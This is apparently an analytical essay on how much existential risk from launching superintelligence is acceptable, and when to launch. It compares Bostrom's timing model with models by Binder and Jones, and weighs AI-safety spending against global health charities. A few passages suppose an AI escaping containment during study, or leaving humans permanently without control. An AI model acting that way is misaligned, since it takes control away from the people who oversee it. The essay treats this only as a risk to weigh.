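Bostrom replies that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggests that selecting and killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results are equally good, and that some people would object to such unequal outcomes. He is right about what the model shows. His moral distinction is less convincing when the risk is high, because executives who launched a system that they expected to kill everyone could hardly claim that they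 had only let technology advance.

### Waiting for the risk to fall

Few people would choose to launch immediately if a short wait made the system much safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed fraction *g* every year. If the risk is *p*₀ today, it falls to *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years, where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Meanwhile people die at the ordinary rate *m*₀. Their expected remaining years of life, if the launch happens at time *t*, are

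*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The part before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch date is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or today if this comes out negative. Rearranging the formula gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), however high it was at the start.

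Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by five percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die of other causes that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting adds only about 1.25 points to the share of people who die. Waiting remains worthwhile until the risk reaches 19%, after 9.4 years. Life expectancy with that wait is about 910 years, compared with 700 with an immediate launch.

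The delays in the next table are Bostrom's, except the one for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. His table lists 14.3 years for that case, but his formula gives 31.4, which is the figure used here. The second column follows from the launch rule.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is below | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
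| 0.1% | 93% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

People should wait longest when the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly but not negligibly. Very fast progress soon makes the system safe enough to launch, while very slow progress leaves little reason to wait. Häggström is appalled that launching immediately can be the best choice even at a 95% risk. In this table, that happens only in the top row, where safety work does not reduce the risk. If the risk is 99% and nothing reduces it, the best choice is never to launch.

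The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate that leaves people 40 more years on average, so 2.5% of them die every year, or 205 million in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the population, because most people alive today are far from old age. If 1% were dying each year at the time of the launch, and the risk fell by a tenth each year, the best delay would be about 17 years instead of 9.4 for a starting risk of 50%, and more than eight years instead of eight months for a starting risk of 20%. There would still be a limit to how long a delay should last, but Bostrom's conclusion that it should usually be less than a decade depends partly on the assumption of a constant death rate.

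### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as one today. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%. At that rate, the expected 1,400 years after a launch are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the expected 40 years without one are worth 18. If safety work never reduces the risk, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also lengthens most of the delays. A 95% risk that falls by only 0.1% a year justifies waiting 784 years, which for people now alive amounts to never launching.

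If life after the launch is twice as good as life today, the 44% limit rises to 72%. But even an infinitely good life would not always justify launching at once, because waiting can improve people's chances of reaching it. With the 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, people should still wait whenever the risk is above 34%. When life after the launch would be much better than life today, discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner rather than later, because impatient people dislike postponing the better life.

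A person may also value each extra year less the more years she already has. Few people would flip a coin to decide whether they die at once or live twice as long. Bostrom represents this with the utility function *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) and sets γ at 0.26, a typical value from health economics. Doubling a lifespan then makes it worth 1.67 times as much, so a person would want at least a 60% chance of winning before taking the gamble. A life of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as one of 40 years but worth only about 14 times as much. Without discounting, this lowers the limit in the now-or-never model only to about 93%.

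The following table adds these changes one at a time, for a risk that falls by a tenth each year.

| What counts | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| With 3% discounting | Now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | Now | Now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
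| And diminishing value of extra years | Now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

Häggström thinks most people's preferences are nothing like this. He guesses that the average person would accept less than a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. If the choice concerned only her own life, refusing a 1% risk would mean that she thought a thousand-year life hardly better than an ordinary one, which would be surprising in anyone willing to have heart surgery. Her refusal is much less surprising if she also objects to gambling with everyone else's life, an objection that her attitude to her own lifespan can't capture.

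### A pause once the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant speed. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into the period until the technology is ready and a deliberate pause afterwards. He assumes the pause begins with weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the pace before the pause, and then very slow progress indefinitely.

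The launch rule explains why the best pause is usually short. While safety work is cutting the risk by 90% a year, it is better to wait until the risk is about 1%. Once the pace drops to 10% a year, any risk below 19% is low enough to launch. So if the fast progress has brought the risk down to 10%, people should launch as soon as progress slows. Bostrom's fuller model, which includes discounting and diminishing value, often gives pauses of months or a few years.

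Counting only people now alive can also favour reaching the technology sooner. Bostrom lets the decision-maker shorten the development period as well as choose how long to pause, and in many scenarios the best launch date is earlier than the default. In some others, developers should hurry to build the system and then spend longer studying it. This approach depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes and has not measured. It also requires people to be able to keep a system that might kill everyone from escaping while they study it.

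Changes in the death rate around that time would affect how long the best pause is. Systems just short of superintelligence might help people make bioweapons, deploy huge numbers of autonomous drones or set off a major war. New medicines would save lives more slowly, since they have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of patients. Bostrom therefore thinks that a sudden change in the death rate would more likely be a rise, which favours a shorter pause. A large fall would favour a longer pause, though not dramatically longer with a 3% discount rate. Even if people stopped dying, impatience for a better life could justify launching eventually.

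Bostrom also considers a case where nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test it each time their work has reduced its risk by another fifth. It fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone has an 80% chance of passing.

Before the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best plan is then to launch sooner after repeated passes and keep working after failures, rather than launch on a fixed date. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they can reveal a very dangerous system. They help only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the system fails.

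### Whose years count most

An average of 40 remaining years hides a conflict between old and young people. If an 80-year-old with eight years left and a 20-year-old with 60 would each get 20 more years from a successful launch, the 80-year-old gains from an immediate launch at any risk below 71%, but the 20-year-old gains only if the risk is below 25%.

The 20-year-old and the 80-year-old disagree even more about waiting. In the model, a successful launch gives everyone the death rate of a healthy young adult, which the 20-year-old already has. She loses almost nothing by waiting a decade, and every improvement in safety helps her. The 80-year-old has about a one-in-eight chance of dying each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, he should want the launch today.

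Bostrom then considers a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. This favours an earlier launch, because people who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them would not live to benefit from a later one. Poor countries have younger populations than rich ones, but this only partly makes up for their shorter life expectancy, which at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest.

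However, old people may not be worse off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer adds little. On this view, the 80-year-old has already had a full life, while the 20-year-old could lose 50 of the years that matter most. Most of the 1,400 years would also be worth very little, so the best launch date would be much later.

Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but little evidence that they would want another thirteen centuries. Someone can also value an 80-year-old's next year highly and still think that a child has a stronger claim to reach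 30.

### Children and the survival of the world

A grandmother who would benefit from an early AI launch may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandson may want it sooner for hers. Bostrom thinks such concerns cancel out. Even if they do, a living person's wish for a longer life does not automatically offset a wish for humanity to survive.

In response to similar criticism, Bostrom said that a wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has postponed. He also said he would not endorse the person-affecting perspective as a complete view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies.

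Including the wish for humanity to survive has little effect on the now-or-never result. Suppose everyone valued humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of their own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence. Never launching would then be worth 80 years to each person and a successful launch 1,440, so the limit would fall only from 97% to 94%. It would fall to 49% if they valued humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own life. If a successful launch added only 20 years, valuing humanity's survival at 40 years would lower the limit from 33% to 20%. The wish would matter more in deciding how long to wait, because humanity is much more likely than an old person to survive a long delay.

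Critics also point out that any earlier generation could have reasoned the same way. If people in 1500 could have risked everyone's death for a small chance of very long lives, the gamble could have been justified under the model, and people alive today might never have been born. Someone with a strict person-affecting view would accept that conclusion. Most people alive today would presumably be glad that their ancestors had no such opportunity.

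### Who agreed to the operation

A heart patient can decide for himself whether to risk surgery, but a superintelligence launch would impose its risks on all 8.2 billion people alive, including those who had refused. Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, an omission he finds shockingly elitist. He concedes that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he instead asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence.

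Bostrom has answered that analysing the risks and benefits can inform a decision whoever makes it, just as it can help a patient who has the final say. He also expects that the actual decision will not come from an ideally legitimate process. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but not of the comparison with surgery, which seems reassuring largely because the patient chooses. Even Häggström's majority would impose the risk on everyone who voted against it.

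The people who make the decision may also have unusual reasons to accept risk. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept even more. One example would be an ageing executive who cared only about living longer.

### Fast development and a short pause

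Bostrom sums up his results in the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the technology, then be ready to slow down before they expand and release it. He offers this only as a possible practical lesson, because nobody can simply choose a launch date.

A pause could go wrong in many ways. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast afterwards. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any such lead is currently only a few months. Government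 bans and international agreements could last longer, but they bring more risk of abuse, cheating or a permanent halt.

Bostrom also worries that a pause might never end, because real decision-makers may always be healthy enough to postpone the launch a little longer, and their successors may do the same. The timing model doesn't have this problem. Its launch rule depends on death rates and the speed of safety progress, so someone who repeats the calculation a year later gets the same launch date.

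Häggström fears that policymakers will use Bostrom's paper to justify speeding up AI development. He regards its restriction to people alive today as a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions by saying he only calculated what one perspective implies. Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work that may never appear. He especially worries that the paper will encourage Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

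Bostrom has conceded that people may quote the paper in this way, and he included clear warnings. Its subtitle is "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", and the version he posted online opens by emphasising that it omits other important factors. Yet his conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that this holds only from a person-affecting perspective. In February 2026 the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the abstract, which includes the surgery comparison and the claim that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". The abstract mentions the person-affecting stance, but a reader who doesn't know the term could easily miss that it excludes everyone not yet born.

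## How much AI risk is acceptable if future generations count

Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, on the total view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. The figure follows from the length of the usable future. Suppose the future lasts *L* years and each year is equally valuable. A delay of *D* years loses a share *D*/*L* of its value, while lowering the risk by *d* gains a share *d*, so the delay is worth it if

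*D* < *d* × *L*.

Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million. The longest delay worth accepting for a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival is greater when survival is in doubt, because a delay loses value only if humanity survives. Over a billion years, a delay of almost 20 million years would break even if it raised the chance of survival from 50% to 51%.

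How long a delay is justified to reduce AI risk depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If the usable future is a million years, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies up to 10,000 years of delay. If Thorstad's 20% risk per century never falls, the same reduction justifies only about five years.

Ten million years is also an upper limit on the delay worth accepting. It isn't an estimate of how long a delay would keep making AI safer, and it leaves out any harm from waiting other than the lost time. Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or something else could end humanity while people wait for safer AI.

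### The risk of waiting and the risk of launching

State risk builds up for as long as people stay in a dangerous situation. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Transition risk comes from moving to a new situation, such as by launching a superintelligence. A successful launch might end much of the state risk, since the system could help defend against bioweapons, nuclear war and hostile AI.

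Binder's 2021 model weighs the two against each other. Let *m* be the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe while people wait, *p*₀ the risk of causing one by launching today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that launch risk. The chance that humanity survives until year *t* and then launches safely is

*P*(*t*) = e^(−*mt*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)).

If *p* is the launch risk at time *t*, this chance is highest when

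*rp*/(1 − *p*) = *m*.

The left-hand side is the proportional rate at which the chance of a safe launch rises. People should therefore wait until that rate falls to the yearly background risk, which happens when *p* = *m*/(*m* + *r*). When the launch risk is low, this means waiting another year if that year's safety work would remove more percentage points of risk than the background risk adds.

Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, while the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The best time to launch is in about 38 years, when the launch risk is 0.94%. Humanity then has about a 95% chance of surviving both risks, compared with 50% if it launches today.

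With 2.5% instead, the yearly death rate Bostrom's calculation uses for people now alive, the best time to launch is again after about nine years, at a risk of 19%. The AI system is the same, but someone who counts only people now alive loses something whenever one of them dies before the launch, whether from cancer or in an extinction, while for the long future it is enough that somebody is still there to launch.

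The next table uses the same rate of safety progress. Its lowest background risk is an upper estimate of natural extinction risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) cite in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Following the economist Nicholas Stern, they also use 0.1% as a rough figure for the current danger from technology.

| Yearly risk while waiting | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if the launch risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
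|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 80 years | 102 years |
| 0.1% | 0.94% | 16 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | None | 17 years |
| 2.5% | 19% | None | 9 years |

Even with almost no background risk, the best wait is about a century, because by then steady progress has made the launch very safe. The two views differ much more when progress is slower. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, someone who counts only the living should launch today, while someone concerned with the long future should wait about 170 years.

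Someone who gives equal weight to present people reaching a safe launch and to humanity reaching one would do best to wait about 16 years in the original example, when the launch risk would be 9%.

Counting future generations can also make a higher risk acceptable. Suppose a constant background risk of 0.1% a year gives humanity another 1,000 years on average, a successful superintelligence would extend that to a billion years, and people must launch it now or never. On the total view, launching would then be better at any risk below 99.9999%, compared with 97% in Bostrom's calculation for the living. The total view otherwise favours low risk because delay loses little of a long future, but that is a reason to wait only if waiting makes the system safer.

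In Binder's model, a safety technique could also backfire. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year and cares only about its own survival. It will launch once the risk is below 8.7%. If a published technique cuts the risk from 12% to 5%, the government launches immediately, though humanity as a whole should have waited another 16 years. Keeping the technique secret would not always help, since a less cautious developer might launch at 12% anyway.

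### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists usually study a different benefit of AI, faster growth in consumption. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress despite existential risk and when it should stop. The figures below come from his 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*.

In his simpler model, running advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. He sets that chance at 1% or 2% and says both values are made up. To compare money with survival, he uses an American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption of $40,000.

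A 1% chance of extinction therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should run the AI. A 2% chance costs 12%, so they should switch it off at once. With a 1% chance, they should stop once growing wealth makes a year of life worth ten times yearly consumption, because the cost then equals the 10% gain.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of the utility function, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones measures it with γ, using the same kind of function that Bostrom applied to years of life. When γ is 1, doubling anyone's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich they are. When γ is above 1, wellbeing approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

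| γ | How long to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The model's result falls from 40 years to none when the yearly risk rises from 1% to 2%, and estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of two. This is good evidence that nobody should base a policy directly on this model.

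Poor people should also accept more risk than rich people. With γ at 2, someone with average American consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth. The limit is 4% for someone with half that consumption and 0.8% for someone with twice as much. This assumes that poor people would share in the growth, which is far from certain.

### Why longer lives raise the limit

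Jones's richer model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk taken when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, which he calls a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

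| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies only a slightly higher risk than 10% growth does, because people are already fairly close to the upper limit on wellbeing. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more. As Jones puts it, mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", so a longer life can compensate directly for a chance of death.

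A simplified calculation shows where the limits of about 27% come from. Without growth, each year of life is equally good, and the value of the future is proportional to one divided by the discount rate. In Jones's baseline this rate is 2%, made up of 1% for impatience (after allowing for births) and 1% for deaths. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. A gamble that could achieve this is worth taking at any risk below 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%.

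Jones then gives later generations more weight by lowering the discount rate. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't affect mortality, the acceptable risk for γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises instead, from 30% to 91%. Longer lives benefit every later generation, and in his model they also make the population grow faster forever. The total discount rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 0.05/0.55, or 91%.

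This result again assumes that the choice is now or never, which is why it seems to contradict the idea that concern for the long future should make people cautious. On the same assumptions, launching 50 years later would reduce the value of a successful launch by about 22%, mostly because the population would have grown more slowly in the meantime. A planner who could use those years to cut the risk from 91% to 50% should certainly wait. Endless population growth is also implausible if land and energy are limited. Jones also tries a version in which the number of births is fixed and AI doubles everyone's lifespan. Without discounting, the highest acceptable risk is then 50%.

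Jones acknowledges that delay could be best while safety is still improving, and he has a separate paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds pauses to the model. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and the corrected results include cases in which pausing is better than not pausing.

### Faster growth through a dangerous period

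In 2020 Aschenbrenner gave an economic argument for the time of perils, which Thorstad doubts. Humanity may have technology advanced enough to destroy civilisation but too little wealth to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first, but improve the long-run chances of survival by ending the dangerous period sooner.

If risk depends only on the current level of technology, faster progress through a dangerous stage improves humanity's chance of surviving it. Suppose the stage carries a 0.5% yearly risk. If it lasts 100 years, humanity has about a 61% chance of surviving it. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is about 78%. Stopping halfway would be worse than either, because the yearly risk would continue forever. In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. People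 might be safer for a while, but they would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

In the simple model, humanity has to cross the peak of the danger whatever its speed, so a higher peak gives it more reason to cross quickly. A forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, includes the objection that the argument probably fails if the peak is high enough. The objection doesn't hold in this model, but it becomes a good one if people can stay below the peak while they develop better protection.

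Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why existential risk might rise and later fall, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. Thorstad criticised the 2020 version of the model, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer version avoids his objection.

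The benefit of speed is fairly small in their own example. They set today's yearly risk at 0.1%, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of long-term survival. A ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump also meant launching superintelligence ten years earlier, the added risk could easily outweigh this gain, since in the timing model ten years of safety work would reduce a launch risk of 5% to 1.7%.

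Their main result concerns the case where every technology that affects risk, including protective ones, accelerates equally. They give a counterexample in which danger grows with technology but protection improves only with time. A large enough acceleration then reduces humanity's chance of lasting survival from positive to zero. AI could resemble this example if companies can buy faster progress in capabilities but safety researchers can't speed up their work to match.

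The result also changes when the danger comes from introducing a technology (transition risk) rather than from having it (state risk). If each dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, speed doesn't affect the total risk. If running several at once makes each more dangerous, faster progress raises the total. In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes their explanation that a trade-off between state and transition risk can put an upper limit on that rate, though it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one for accelerating AI in particular.

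### When the long future favours speed

The timing rule also gives the level of background risk, meaning existential risk from sources other than superintelligence, at which people should stop waiting. If launching superintelligence carries a 5% risk that falls by a tenth each year, that level is about 0.55% a year, or roughly a 43% chance of an existential catastrophe over a century. If the launch risk is 20%, the background risk has to reach 2.6% a year, or about 23% over a decade. Someone who expects pandemics that are cheap to engineer to make the 2030s that dangerous could reasonably want superintelligence soon. Bostrom thinks background risk seems likely to increase as powerful technologies other than AI emerge.

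Only risks that superintelligence would remove count towards these thresholds, because a danger that would continue after the launch is no reason to launch sooner.

Launching sooner may also be better if a delay would change who builds the system. Suppose a careful developer could launch today at a 5% risk or wait two years and lower it to 4%. If there is a one-in-five chance that a reckless competitor launches during the wait, at a 30% risk, waiting raises the average risk to 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%, or 9.2%. The careful developer should launch now, unless it can persuade the competitor to wait too.

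The competitor might also succeed in controlling its system and use it to rule everyone else. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, reports Aschenbrenner's fear of authoritarian control, particularly if China gains superintelligence first, and compares it with Ord's scenario of a permanent totalitarian "world in chains". A longtermist has to include that outcome in the launch risk, even if nobody dies. But companies in every country can use this argument to justify racing, and if they all do, they lose the time that would have made their systems safer.

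A delay might also never end. *longtermists should worry about ai not being developed* argues that a global pause would make permanent stagnation more likely, and that a very large future is practically out of reach without advanced AI. If so, even a small chance of a permanent halt matters. If a pause has a 5% chance of lasting forever and an immediate launch has a 20% risk, the pause has to bring the launch risk below about 16% to be worthwhile. That is not a very demanding requirement for several years of serious safety work. It would be even easier to meet if humanity could have a good future on Earth without superintelligence.

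### What the models leave out

In Binder's and Jones's models, a single decision-maker chooses for humanity. The forum post *modifying jones ai dilemma model* assumes that society can decide collectively about AI but calls this "a big if". In practice, companies choose for themselves, and the people who gain most from launching an AI system bear only a small part of its total risk.

The models also leave out rights, so Häggström's objection about consent applies to them, however many future lives a launch would make possible. At the 0.94% risk allowed under Binder's rule, the expected number of deaths among people now alive would still be 77 million. Future people can't consent to the launch or to the delay, so a consent requirement protects only the living. Refusing to launch also leaves everyone exposed to the background risk, although many people think imposing a danger is worse than failing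 to remove one.

Binder treats every successful launch as equally good and leaves out futures worse than extinction. Both simplifications matter a lot to anyone who counts future lives. If a misaligned system might create vast numbers of suffering minds, people should wait for a lower risk than Binder's rule recommends. If flourishing AI successors would make up for much of the loss of humanity, as Barnett believes, people could accept a higher risk.

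A single launch date is also a simplification, because developers may release many systems, each more capable than the last and with its own dangers. Accepting a 1% risk of extinction every year would mean a 63% chance of extinction within a century. The case for taking a risk under the timing rule depends on the assumption that a successful launch makes the world safe afterwards.

Civilisation's ability to recover from a catastrophe affects both sides of the calculation. Suppose a collapse would set civilisation back by 10,000 years before it recovered. Lowering the chance of that collapse by ten percentage points saves an expected 1,000 years. In a billion-year future, that is worth only as much as lowering existential risk by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, though it would matter far more to the people who would die in the collapse.

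The risk figure that goes into the same formula may therefore differ between the two views. For example, a launch might have a 4% chance of killing everyone, a 3% chance of killing 80% of people before the survivors recover, and a 3% chance of leaving humans comfortable but permanently without control of a future that loses nearly all its value. For people now alive, the expected share killed is 4% + 0.8 × 3%, or 6.4%. The expected loss of future value is about 4% + 3%, or 7%, because the loss of control counts almost fully and the near-extinction hardly counts. Safety work that prevented only the near-extinction would lower the first figure by more than a third and leave the second almost unchanged.

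## Whether reducing AI risk saves present lives more cheaply than global health work

A donor who counts only people alive today can compare AI safety with medicine by working out what it costs to save a life in each. For safety work,

cost per expected life saved = *S* / (Δ*p* × *N*),

where *S* is the money spent, Δ*p* is the resulting fall in the probability that AI kills everyone, and *N* is the number of people alive. If some catastrophes would kill only part of the population, Δ*p* is the fall in the expected share killed.

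The usual benchmark for medicine comes from GiveWell, a non-profit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists four programmes, with average costs per life saved in 2022–2024 of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for malaria nets. GiveWell's newest large grant pays for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, these nets should avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

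At $4,500 per life, $1 billion of global health work saves about 220,000 people. With 8.2 billion people alive, $1 billion of safety work saves as many in expectation if it lowers the risk of universal death by 0.0027 percentage points, or about one in 37,000. The break-even reduction is 0.0035 percentage points at GiveWell's lowest cost per life and 0.0022 at its highest.

This threshold is more demanding when the risk is smaller. The $1 billion has to remove 1/370 of the risk if AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and 1/37 if the chance is 0.1%. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which works out to $12,200 for each life saved among people now alive. On their figures, a donor who counts only people alive today would do better to buy malaria nets.

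### Early estimates for people now alive

A rough estimate from 2018 covered all extinction risks together and counted only the 7.6 billion people then alive. Their average age was 38 and life expectancy was 70.5, so they stood to lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. The estimate assumed that the risk of extinction was 1% over the century, spread evenly, and that spending $1 billion a year would remove a hundredth of that risk. The mean cost came to $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

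The mean of $9,200 per year of life overstates the cost of safety work. It averages the costs across many simulated cases, and cases in which the money achieves very little presumably pull it up. Someone who wants to save as many years as possible in expectation should instead divide the cost by the expected number of years. In the same model, $1 billion saves about 330,000 years of life in expectation, or one year for every $3,000. Either figure is lower than the cost per year of life of much healthcare in rich countries, but far higher than that of GiveWell's programmes, where $4,500 per life is $75 per year if a child saved from malaria lives another 60 years.

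A comparison made in 2022 came out the other way. It started from Ord's 10% estimate of existential risk from AI and borrowed a guess that an extra $100 million a year would cut that risk by 1%. The guess didn't specify how many years of spending this would take, so the comparison assumed 30, for a total of $3 billion. It also had to decide whether "1%" meant one percentage point or a hundredth of the risk, and chose the second as more reasonable. With eight billion people alive, the cost per life is

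$3 billion / (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1) = $375.

The other figures in the comparison, some of them equally rough, were as follows.

| Use of the money | Cost per human life, or equivalent, saved |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Extreme pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

AI safety looks twelve times as cost-effective as global health here, yet the comparison's conclusion was that a strong preference for reducing existential risk may require caring about future people, because differences of ten or even a hundred times were too small to settle the matter with such uncertain inputs. This caution is sensible for a guess about the effect of $100 million a year, but a twelvefold advantage is still some reason to prefer safety work.

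The 2018 and 2022 estimates both counted only people alive at the time, but they differ in their factual assumptions. The 2018 estimate used a risk one-tenth as large, and a cost about 33 times as high for removing 1% of that risk. As a result, $1 billion lowers the risk more than 300 times as much in the 2022 estimate as in the 2018 one.

### Counting the next few generations

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, extended the count to everyone who lives during the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until today's grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren have died. It counted nobody after that, so its result doesn't depend on the later fall in risk that Thorstad doubts.

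The analysis covers twelve scenarios for a $100 million project. Each specifies the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, how much harm it does if it backfires, and how much it lowers the risk if it succeeds, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per $1 billion. In the least favourable scenario, the project has a 20% chance of having any effect and, if it has one, a 45% chance of making things worse.

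| Scenario | Expected fall in risk per $1 billion, in basis points | Years of healthy life gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 7 | 7.2 | 844 |
| Malaria nets, for comparison | – | 19.1 |

AI safety work becomes more cost-effective than bed nets somewhere between the first two scenarios. At roughly 1.5 basis points, it is about ten times as cost-effective, and Rethink Priorities treats a tenfold difference as the smallest worth relying on. Three further scenarios yield even more, up to 67,125 years per $1,000, but they are considered implausible in the analysis.

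Counting later generations considerably strengthens the case for safety work. The results imply that about 1.2 trillion years of life are at stake, including the benefit of preventing smaller catastrophes, compared with 330 billion for people alive today. Counting them is still far from strong longtermism, since most people can imagine caring about their great-grandchildren.

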